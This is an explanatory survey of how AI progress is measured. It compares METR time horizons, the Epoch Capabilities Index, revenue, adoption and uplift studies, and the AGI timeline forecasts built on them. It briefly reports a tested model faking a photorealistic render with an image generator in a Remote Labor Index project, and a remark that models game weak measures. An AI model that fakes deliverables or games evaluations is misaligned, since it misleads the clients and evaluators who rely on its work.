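# Measuring AI progress: benchmarks versus revenue and adoption

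## The question and the case for economic measures

People measure progress in artificial intelligence (AI) with both tests and economic data. In tests, researchers give every model the same tasks and compare the scores. Economic measures track how many people use AI, what customers pay for it, and how much more firms produce with its help. In 2025 and 2026, scores rose quickly on many tests, while AI still did only a small share of the world's paid work. Some researchers infer from this that the tests overstate what the models can do and that economic measures are more reliable. Others answer that economies absorb any new technology slowly, so a low economic figure is weak evidence about the technology itself.

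The choice of measure matters most for forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive work. There is no agreed test for AGI, and forecasters who use different measures predict dates decades apart for its arrival.

### From capability to output

A model affects the economy through a chain of steps. The first is capability, which is what the model can do when someone sets it up well and asks it to, whether or not anyone uses it in practice. A developer turns that capability into a product, such as a chatbot or a code editor. Adoption follows when a person or firm starts using the product, and diffusion is the spread of that use through the economy. The developer earns revenue from customers who pay. If firms then produce more with AI than they did without it, this raises gross domestic product (GDP), the value of all final goods and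 services an economy produces in a year.

Each common measure of AI progress covers only one stage. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 slide talk, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan pairs benchmarks with capabilities, uplift studies with products, surveys with early adoption, and economic indicators with the final stage, in which organisations adapt. Adding revenue gives the following chain.

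| Link | What happens | What observes it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A model can do a task | Benchmarks: fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, for comparing models |
| Product | A tool makes the model useful at work | Uplift: how many times faster people work with AI than without it (2x means half the time) |
| Adoption and diffusion | People and firms start using the tool, and its use spreads | Surveys and usage records |
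| Revenue | Customers pay the developer | Annualized revenue, or run rate: recent revenue scaled up to a full year, for example last month's times twelve |
| Output | Firms produce more | Productivity and GDP |

Capability and revenue can change independently. Suppose a company has 20 million subscribers who each pay $20 a month, which gives it an annual run rate of $4.8 billion. If it switches to a model that makes half as many mistakes, and its price and subscriber count stay the same, capability rises but the run rate doesn't. If it keeps the old model and signs up 5 million people in a new country at the same price, the run rate rises to $6 billion but capability doesn't change. Inferring capability from revenue, or economic impact from a test score, therefore requires assumptions about how they are linked, and most of the dispute over measures is about those assumptions.

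### Paid work as the test

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu judge AI progress by the automation of paid work. Both worked on forecasts at Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, before co-founding Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work. They explained their view in an April 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, an investor in Mechanize.

Erdil and Besiroglu wanted to date the arrival of an AI that could do everything a remote worker does. Erdil put it around 2045, and Besiroglu about five years sooner. Erdil did not think a trend line could settle the date. The most direct measure of automation is the share of the economy that AI has automated, and that share was so small that extrapolating it would put full automation centuries away, which he didn't believe either. Besiroglu counted abilities instead. In about ten years AI had mastered complex games,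 then language, then perhaps abstract reasoning with code and mathematics, or roughly one large ability for every three years and every thousandfold increase in computing power. Other abilities were still missing, such as coherence over very long stretches of work. He thought developers could multiply computing power by perhaps another thousand to ten thousand before the cost reached a sizable fraction of world output. The count is rough, because dividing the abilities more finely would give a different rate, but it explains why he could accept rapid progress on tests and still expect a long wait.

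Erdil's objection to test scores starts from the idea that a job is more than any one of its tasks. Travel agents spend only a small part of their working day booking flights, so an AI that books flights perfectly would still leave most of the job undone. Patel objected that the rest of computer work consists of tasks much like booking a flight. Erdil replied that everything a person does consists of simple body movements, and that the difficulty is in combining them.

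Erdil also distrusted the way testers choose tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. Patel cited METR's finding that this time horizon was doubling about every seven months. Erdil answered that METR had to pick compact tasks with a clear score to have a test at all, and that AI researchers do not spend their days on such problems. A person who solves them is probably a good researcher, because the relevant skills go together in people, but they may not in a model. Besiroglu gave the example of OpenAI's o3-mini-high, which that spring was perhaps the best model at competitive programming but not the best at helping people write code. Erdil added that most of the enterprise revenue was going to Anthropic's Claude. If they were right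 about the two models, spending was a better guide than contest scores to which one was more useful.

Even so, neither Erdil nor Besiroglu treats revenue as a simple gauge. When Patel asked what would change his mind, Besiroglu named a model that could play an unfamiliar, newly released video game through to the end, and revenue of $500 billion at OpenAI. Revenue of $100 billion would not move him much, as he already gave it about a 40 percent chance. Patel thought this too strict, arguing that if people willingly pay $100 billion for a system, that is good evidence that it accomplishes their goals. Erdil replied that people pay trillions for oil, and that such spending does not show that a product is about to transform the world economy. More generally, revenue shows that a product is worth its price to someone, but not how wide a range of work it can do, which is what Erdil and Besiroglu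 care about.

A historical explanation for the use of artificial tasks comes from a 2025 essay in Epoch AI's *Gradient Updates*, a newsletter whose pieces give their writers' views and not necessarily Epoch's. The essay traces the gap between benchmarks and economic impact to what the test designers expected of language models. In 2016, language model researchers tended not to think of the models as candidates for useful work. They chose simple tasks that were easy to grade and within reach of the models of the day, and the models then improved faster than they had expected.

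If that is the full explanation, better tasks should close the gap, and there is no need to turn to revenue. Epoch itself still publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines each model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. In August 2026, Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer*, by Greg Burnham, argued for designing benchmarks around questions of economic impact. However, the newer tests don't fully answer Erdil's objection, because they still leave out the other duties of a job like the travel agent's. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three benchmarks of paid digital work outside coding: the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and APEX-Agents. They expected scores to rise along with real usefulness, but they judged the tasks too self-contained for a high score to imply that AI could take over a whole profession.

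### Missing ability or slow diffusion

Patel (2025) drew a stronger inference from the economy than his guests had. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, a Dwarkesh Podcast essay dated 2 June 2025, he argued that large companies had not rebuilt their work around AI because it was hard to get ordinary human-like labour out of the models, not because their management was stodgy. He called continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience on the job, a huge bottleneck. He based his view partly on the more than a hundred hours he had spent building small AI tools for his podcast.

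In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), he turned this into an argument about money. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year. If models could do what these workers do, companies would spend trillions on them. He estimated that the AI labs' revenue was short of this by a factor of about ten thousand. The argument would hold even if the factor were only a thousand. Even the $500 billion that would have impressed Besiroglu is at most 5 percent of what knowledge workers earn.

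People who believed the models were already good enough usually blamed the shortfall on slow diffusion. Patel called this "cope". He argued that companies hire all the time and that skilled immigrants fit into an economy at once, a comparison he took from the researcher Steven Byrnes. A human-like AI should fit in even faster, because it could read a firm's messages and files in minutes, and a firm that had vetted one copy could start another without the usual risk of a bad hire.

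A dinner conversation with a biologist and an AI researcher illustrated what Patel thought the models lacked. The biologist's recent work included judging whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The AI researcher said that one could easily train a model to do that. Patel saw the need for such training as the problem. In his view, human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a training process for each small task in each laboratory. He saw further evidence of this limitation in the AI labs' spending on environments where models practise using a web browser or Excel, which would be pointless if models were about to learn such skills on the job.

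Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor explain the same shortfall in the opposite way. In their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to be profound but to take decades. In September 2025 they restated the thesis in a guide on their newsletter of the same name, arguing that AI's impact will be gradual even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. They divide the path to that impact into four stages (methods, products, early adoption, adaptation), each slowed by something different. Researchers herd around popular ideas. Developers struggle to turn a model that can do a task into a product that does it reliably. Users need time to learn, and they adopt AI more slowly still where errors could do serious harm. Organisations, laws and professional norms change last, often only when many parties act together. Narayanan points out in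 his slides that factories had to reorganise before they benefited from electrification. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the harm from the delay is obvious.

Their evidence is that AI use is lighter than headline adoption figures suggest. One survey found that 40 percent of US adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but that use took up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours, which implied a labour productivity gain of less than one percentage point. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of its users chose one on any given day. Use jumped when GPT-5 began to switch between models automatically. This last case fits poorly with Patel's argument, because the capability was available and few people used it. It also doesn't support the case for a delay of decades,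 because one change to the product removed much of the obstacle.

The disagreement is about whether AI enters a firm like a new employee or like new machinery. Revenue measures capability almost directly if Patel is right, but mostly measures adoption if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, in which case a very capable model could still earn little. Low revenue alone cannot settle this, because both accounts predict it. A workplace with few barriers to adoption is a better test. Patel's podcast is a small operation that he was eager to automate, yet he still could not get the labour he wanted from AI. This is a single case, but slow institutions do not explain it. The two sides also disagree less than they seem to, because Narayanan and Kapoor count unreliability among the obstacles at the product stage, and a model that cannot learn the habits of a particular office will be unreliable there.

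Narayanan and Kapoor also drew a different objection from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon takes over AI research. The group's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (July 2025) argues that they studied the most cautious users, such as hospitals buying prediction software, when the most aggressive users set the pace of adoption. It cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. It adds that hours of use are a poor measure, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon. It suggests that the simplest measure of how much AI matters to its users might be what they are willing to pay, which was growing at a historic rate.

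Narayanan and Kapoor replied in their September guide that figures for doctors' AI use combine trivial uses with serious ones. In an American Medical Association survey, most doctors used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes, and the share asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis was about 12 percent in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. The wide gap between 76 and 12 percent suggests that the surveys asked about different things, and that "use" means little without a specified task.

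The AI Futures Project expects AI labs to be among the first to adopt advanced AI, because they face little regulation and are highly skilled, and to use it to speed up AI research. What happens in hospitals and law firms would then matter much less to the pace of AI progress. The project watches for a milestone called the Automated Coder, the stage at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Still, it has not dismissed economic data, and in August 2026 it published a timelines update titled "Uplift and Revenue".

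### The positions in November 2026

Patel has come to accept much of this. In December 2025 he mocked the idea that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn would discover how to build AGI. He expected that by 2030 the labs would be earning hundreds of billions of dollars, but that much knowledge work would still be beyond AI. Eleven months later, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) forecast superintelligence by 2030 and thought AIs as good as the best human AI researchers were at most a couple of years away.

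Models' progress in mathematics was much of the reason he changed his mind. Within about two years they had gone from failing high-school competition problems to solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of a short list of famous open questions, without showing any talent for posing deep questions of their own. He argued that AI research suits such models even better than mathematics, because a lab mainly wants to know whether a change makes training more efficient or a model smarter, and it can measure that. He also pointed to signs that AI was already speeding up work inside the labs, including Anthropic's report that Claude led more than 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February.

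Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, still argues that AI earns so little outside the labs because models' inability to learn holds them back at work. His example is that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems but could not be his video editor. He no longer thinks this weakness implies a long wait for superintelligence, because he now expects narrow progress in AI research to come first and to supply the general abilities later. Cindy Wu objected that defining a good measure of general ability is most of the work, and that models learn to game a poor one. Patel answered that good measures exist, such as test scores for how well a model predicts text it has not seen or how fast it masters a new video game. On his present view, revenue from ordinary firms would rise only late in the process, so low revenue before then would not be a sign that superintelligence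 is far off.

Erdil, who has moved to Google DeepMind, still thinks that sequence is unlikely. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he put the chance of a "software-only singularity", in which AIs improve AI many times over with a fixed amount of computing power, at 10 to 20 percent over the next three years. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put it above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, somewhat earlier than the 2045 he gave for remote work alone. He also expects that during 2027 AIs will be able to beat any game on Steam, the online games store. Besiroglu had said a similar feat would change his mind, and Erdil now expects it more than a decade before AI can do all paid work.

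## Benchmarks, task time horizons and the forecasts built on them

Kokotajlo's early dates come largely from extrapolating benchmarks. Ordinary benchmarks are hard to extrapolate because their scores can't exceed 100 percent and no longer separate the best models near that limit. METR looked for a scale that had no ceiling and had meaning outside the test, and chose how long tasks take humans.

### How METR measures a time horizon

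In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) began with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They ranged from picking out the shell script from four file names, which takes a person about three seconds, to longer tasks such as speeding up a program for testing trading strategies, which takes about eight hours. The researchers timed professionals, who had about five years' experience on average, on most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. Each model then tried each task about eight times, and the researchers scored each attempt as a pass or a fail.

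Models pass short tasks more often than long ones. For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to its success rate against the logarithm of task length:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. For each model, the fit gives β, the steepness of the curve, and h, the task length at which p is one half, called the 50% time horizon. Suppose h is two hours and β is 1. The model has a 50% chance of success on a two-hour task, 80% on a half-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore half an hour, a quarter of its 50% horizon. For the models in the 2025 paper, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

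Horizons rose from two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from April 2025. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the horizons gave a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, the figure Patel had cited to Erdil.

The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model can work, and models usually finish several times faster than people do. METR's professionals were new to the project behind each task. In a small trial on METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers, and the models' results matched the contractors' times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer.

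Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and METR put its time horizon at at least 16 hours. A working month of 167 hours is 10.4 times as long, or about 3.4 doublings. If the trend continues, those doublings would take 24 months at a seven-month doubling time, or 14 months at a four-month doubling time, which is closer to the rate since 2023. Counting from the release, a one-month horizon would arrive between mid-2027 and spring 2028. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues expected it between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

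### Where the task suite runs out

The 16-hour estimate is the weak point in this calculation. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, including 31 that would take a person eight hours or more, up from 14. It had human times for only 5 of those 31 and estimated the rest. No task was longer than 30 hours. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it passes, and the best models were passing most of the suite. The interval for Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, reaching one month would take 17 months from the lower end and 6 from the upper. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

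For models near the top of the suite, the estimated horizon also depends on performance on very easy tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, the leader before Mythos Preview, had a horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95 percent interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR (2026) altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell to 9 hours, even though its results had improved. The few real failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve slope more gently, so it reached 50 percent at a longer task length. Excluding METR's public tasks also lowered the estimate, to about 7 hours, mainly because Opus 4.6 had done very well on a handful of public machine-learning tasks.

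The estimated growth rate is more robust than any single horizon estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) propagated the uncertainty in human completion times through METR's analysis and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. A systematic error in those times as large as the spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but it would not change the trend's slope if it affected all models alike. The choice of tasks affects the slope more. With the January suite, METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

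Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder to achieve than others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used the results of 26 models to estimate how hard each of the 228 tasks is for AI. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, and elsewhere it rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the time humans take. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but anyone who extends the trend past METR's longest tasks has to assume that difficulty keeps rising there at a rate similar to the one already measured.

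METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, concluded on 20 November that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at work that requires judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Erdil had complained that METR's tasks were compact and easy to score, and these results suggest that choosing such tasks made the models look more capable than they were.

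### One index from many benchmarks

The ECI gets round the ceiling of any single test, because harder benchmarks take over as models outgrow the easier ones. It draws on 37 benchmarks, according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* The equation, as Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, explains it, has the same S-shape as METR's:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. With α at 1, a model one unit below a benchmark's difficulty scores 27 percent, and a model two units above it scores 88 percent. Using only the scores, Epoch finds the values of C, D and α that together fit them best. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared if other models' scores link their benchmarks.

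Lewis objects that this scale has no natural unit. Epoch changed the numbering, so GPT-5's score went from 2.7 to 150, but this is as harmless as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit. The distance between two models is a bigger problem because it depends on the S-shape, which Epoch assumes is the same for every benchmark. Without that assumption, the data show which of two models is better but not by how much. Test designers also aim for tasks that separate the current models, so a change in the tests can look like a change in the pace of AI progress. Both the ECI and METR's horizons show faster growth from 2024, and Lewis suspects that a shared measurement flaw could explain this.

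Time horizons don't measure capability in constant units. If each hour of horizon represented the same amount of capability, the increase from about 5 hours for Opus 4.5 to about 12 for Opus 4.6 would be larger than all earlier progress in AI. Lewis regards the ECI's nearly straight line and METR's steep exponential as the same progress plotted on different vertical axes. This objection weakens every claim about the rate of progress, but it doesn't affect the ranking of models.

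In Epoch AI's August essay, Burnham leaves open what the ECI means. Benchmark scores in different fields rise together, perhaps because models have some general ability, or perhaps only because AI companies work on many fields at once. Burnham still finds the ECI very useful for detecting an acceleration, and hopes that a point on it might correspond to an amount of revenue.

Burnham's case for benchmarks is stronger where a test isolates one ability. In EBR-bench, a model plays the same long board game repeatedly. As of August, models played it reasonably well from the start but hardly improved with practice. Improving with practice is close to the learning on the job that Patel thinks models lack, and a revenue figure could not isolate it. In MirrorCode, models build large software packages from scratch. They do nearly as well in programming languages with little training material as in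 common ones, which is evidence that they do more than repeat what they have practised. Burnham also expects more case studies such as Andon Café, a real café that an AI agent owns and runs.

Before METR's suite saturated, the logarithm of the time horizon closely tracked the ECI, so forecasters now use a new model's ECI to estimate the horizon that METR can no longer measure. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, checked such estimates against data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. If the companies count the hours of staff who know the code, the 5- to 18-fold difference between contractors and maintainers would explain much of this gap. It would not explain why OpenAI's internal horizon, as Naam also found, grew much more slowly from June to October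 than the extrapolations implied. This widening gap means that the forecast growth rate is too high for this kind of work, whereas a constant gap would only delay the forecast by a fixed number of doublings.

### From time horizons to uplift and revenue

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) includes a simple revenue forecast. The leading AI companies' combined revenue was about $20 billion a year and growing about 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world's GDP, around the end of 2031. The project gave this forecast some weight, but noted that every earlier fast-growing technology sector had levelled off. Revenue trends also change often, and the project wanted to predict what drives the changes. In addition, no one could say how much revenue would indicate AGI. The project preferred to use time horizons, and judged METR's suite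 the best available benchmark to extrapolate to very capable AIs.

The project's model extends METR's line but also tracks effective compute, the computing power used in training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Growth in effective compute can slow as chips, energy or investment run short, and speed up as AI takes over AI research. The model also allows each doubling of the horizon to come more easily than the last, on the reasoning that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. The project's previous model predicted full automation of coding in 2027 or 2028, and the new one predicted it in 2032. Most of the change came from modeling research automation differently rather than from new data, so the assumptions around the METR trend shifted the forecast by several years.

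By August 2026 the project was less satisfied with time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that nobody knew what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Forecasters also disagreed strongly about how far the growth of horizons would outpace an exponential, which could greatly change the forecast date. The update added two other ways to estimate the effective compute that an Automated Coder requires, one based on coding uplift and one on revenue. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead preferred uplift because they were much less uncertain about the level of uplift that full automation of coding would imply.

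Kokotajlo's version of the uplift forecast needs only three numbers: current uplift, the uplift of an Automated Coder, and a doubling time. He put current uplift at 2x and an Automated Coder's at 20x. Because an uplift of 1x means that AI adds nothing, he extrapolates uplift minus one, which he expected to double every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the forecast puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

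| Uplift now | Uplift needed | Doubling time of uplift minus one | Months to Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 20x | 5 months | 21 |
| 1.2x | 20x | 5 months | 33 |
| 4x | 20x | 5 months | 13 |
| 2x | 32x | 5 months | 25 |
| 2x | 20x | 3.5 months | 15 |

The 32x is the median in the project's full model, and using it changes the forecast by only four months. Present uplift is more of a problem. The 1.2x is the top of the range in a METR study of developers, which METR itself thought too low, and the 4x is the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff, who may overstate how much the tool helps. Switching between these two figures moves the forecast by 20 months. The doubling time also comes mostly from Anthropic's surveys. They imply a doubling time of about two months, which the forecasters lengthened to about 3.5 because Mythos Preview scored above Anthropic's long-run ECI trend.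 Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

The revenue anchor starts from how fast AI revenue has risen with the ECI. The authors lower that rate because they expect it to slow. They still have to choose a revenue level that represents an Automated Coder, which is close to the difficulty they raised in December.

All three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found surprising and somewhat encouraging. The agreement makes it less likely that the result depends on one badly chosen threshold. But the methods are far from independent. Each sets a single quantity, the effective compute an Automated Coder needs, inside the same model of how compute and research automation will grow. The ECI helps to set both the uplift and revenue trends, and it moved closely with time horizons. The same three people chose the parameters, already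 knowing roughly what they expected. After weighing everything, they still gave different medians for the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo's was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029, and Eli Lifland's was January 2030, with a 90th percentile of 2070.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published an estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models on AECI, the company's internal version of the ECI, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's broader judgment was that capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR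 thought that AI probably caused most of the speed-up.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR adds that much of that evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

The index figure also depends on where the acceleration begins. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes trends that Anthropic had fitted after Mythos Preview. If the change began with Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.86-fold. If it began with Opus 4.6, growth rose more than fourfold, though over only two months. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a single jump at Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier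 slope, fitted quite well. On that reading, progress is still faster, but part of the gain came from a jump that need not recur. Lewis's objection also applies, because the claim that growth has nearly doubled holds only if a point on the index means the same in 2026 as in 2024.

If the estimate is right, AI must be speeding up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, explained why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Capabilities grow through better software and more computing power, so AI has to speed up software progress two- to threefold to double the total. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If that counts as much as their labour, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in software, or about 4 to 9 times. Good ideas also become harder to find, which raises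 Cotra's rough estimate to 10x. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12x. With 10x in place of 2x, Kokotajlo's August formula gives about 5 months instead of 21, although Cotra's figure covers all research labour and Kokotajlo's covers only coding.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, five days after the assessment. They took it to mean that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it historically had. In August, even their most aggressive model run had given less than a 4 percent chance of this by November. The agreement among the three anchors did not prevent the error, because all three were inputs to the model whose forecast of the pace was wrong.

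All the authors now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, meaning AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. Extending the recent pace in a straight line gives a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027, while extending staff-reported uplift gives mid-2028. When they keep only the runs of their old model that match a 1.7x acceleration in November, the median date is February 2027. It moves later if the runs must also match an acceleration of only 1.2x in May.

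Lifland and colleagues say METR's assessment influenced the new dates more than anything else. The dates therefore depend heavily on one company's results over a year and on evidence that few people have seen. The forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, although the forecasters say a slowdown is now urgent.

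## Trials on real work

To find out whether higher benchmark scores carry over to paid work, researchers have built benchmarks from paid tasks and timed people doing their own jobs with and without AI. Their results range from agents that fail almost every project to staff who say AI makes them four times as fast. Much of that range comes from differences in the tasks and people they studied.

### Freelance projects and office tasks

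*Remote Labor Index* (RLI; Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects that people had already completed, most of which were bought from freelancers on Upwork. The projects include architecture, product design, video animation and data analysis. On average, they had taken 29 hours and cost $633. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and trained evaluators compare its output with the freelancer's. The agent passes if a reasonable client would accept its output as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects an agent passes. In October 2025, the best agent's rate was 2.5 percent, or 6 of the 240 projects.

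OpenAI had released GDPval a month earlier. Its 1,320 tasks come from 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP. Experts wrote the tasks, which include preparing a price quote for a buyer of medical equipment and compiling a report on an insurance claim. Professionals needed about seven hours for each. Other experts compare the AI's output with a professional's and pick the better one or declare a tie. At release, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied about 48 percent of the time. By February 2026, according to Brand and Burnham, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74 percent, while the best score on RLI was 4 percent.

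Both benchmarks count how often AI does at least as well as a professional, so the gap between their results comes mainly from the kind of work. GDPval is mostly research and writing that produces text or Office files, and models were already good at this. RLI is mostly visual and audio work, and the agents had poor tools for it. They worked on a Linux desktop, where Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 don't run, and at first they had only an hour per project.

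The choice of tasks also made RLI harder for AI than freelance work in general. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that evaluators could not easily inspect in a web viewer, including back-end programming, which suits AI unusually well. They argue that earlier benchmarks had the opposite fault, because software, research and writing make up a much larger share of those tests than of the freelance market. Neither RLI nor GDPval is a random sample of paid work, so neither score estimates the share of paid work that AI can do.

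Later results cast doubt on Brand and Burnham's view that the length of RLI's projects also helped to explain the low scores. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, models did no worse on projects that had taken freelancers longer. Models still fail at transcribing music, which is quick for a professional, but they can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. METR's time horizon depends on longer tasks being harder, so the center doesn't calculate one for RLI.

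By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had an automation rate of 15.8 percent, compared with 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5. The Decoder reported 16.1 percent for Fable 5, based on the 218 projects that evaluators could score before the US government restricted access to the model. If Fable 5 had failed every unscored project, its rate would have been 14.6 percent, still well above those of the other models.

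Better models account for only part of the rise from 2.5 percent. The testers now allow up to 24 hours per project, supply more than 30 professional applications, and have a second agent criticise the work until it accepts the result or the budget runs out. These changes make the test a fairer measure of capability, but they also make the old and new scores hard to compare. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other two, because its developer charges more per unit of text.

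If every attempt used its full $150 budget, each success would cost about $950, more than the average freelancer charged. The real cost is lower because most attempts stop short of the limit, but a client would also have to pay someone to find out which sixth of the work was acceptable.

Checking the models' work is hard to automate. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and calibrated it so that its average for four earlier models matched the human evaluators'. It then passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3 percent for human evaluators, and 18.8 percent of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a photorealistic view of a bathroom, and an evaluator had to open the 3D model to notice. The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could be useful for comparing them.

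Brand and Burnham call the tasks in GDPval and RLI self-contained because the agent gets everything it needs and nothing else, works alone and delivers once. It can't ask the client what they meant, and unlike an employee, it doesn't have to know a company's policies or history. APEX-Agents scatters the relevant documents among unrelated files. Its tasks in banking, consulting and law take people only about two hours, yet the top score in February was 30 percent. The unrelated files may partly explain the low score, but its designers also revised the tasks to make them harder for models. Brand and Burnham expect agents that score high on such benchmarks to change office work as coding agents changed programming, with people spending less time producing work and more time delegating and checking it.

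### Timing developers with and without AI

An uplift experiment times people rather than scoring the AI alone, so it includes the time they spend delegating work to the AI and checking the results. METR ran the best-known one between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks they needed to do on projects they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI, and paid them $150 an hour to do the work and record their time.

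Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20 percent. Because METR assigned AI at random, the slowdown cannot have come from developers saving AI for their hardest tasks. But the trial covers only people who already knew their code, which leaves AI less to contribute, and they mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are now far out of date.

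In August 2025, METR began a larger experiment with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR 2026). AI cut the time tasks took by 18 percent for the 10 developers who had been in the first trial and by 4 percent for the 47 new ones, which means they worked about 1.2 and 1.04 times as fast. The confidence intervals run from a 38 percent cut in time to a 9 percent increase for the returning developers, and from a 15 percent cut to a 9 percent increase for the new ones, so both include no effect.

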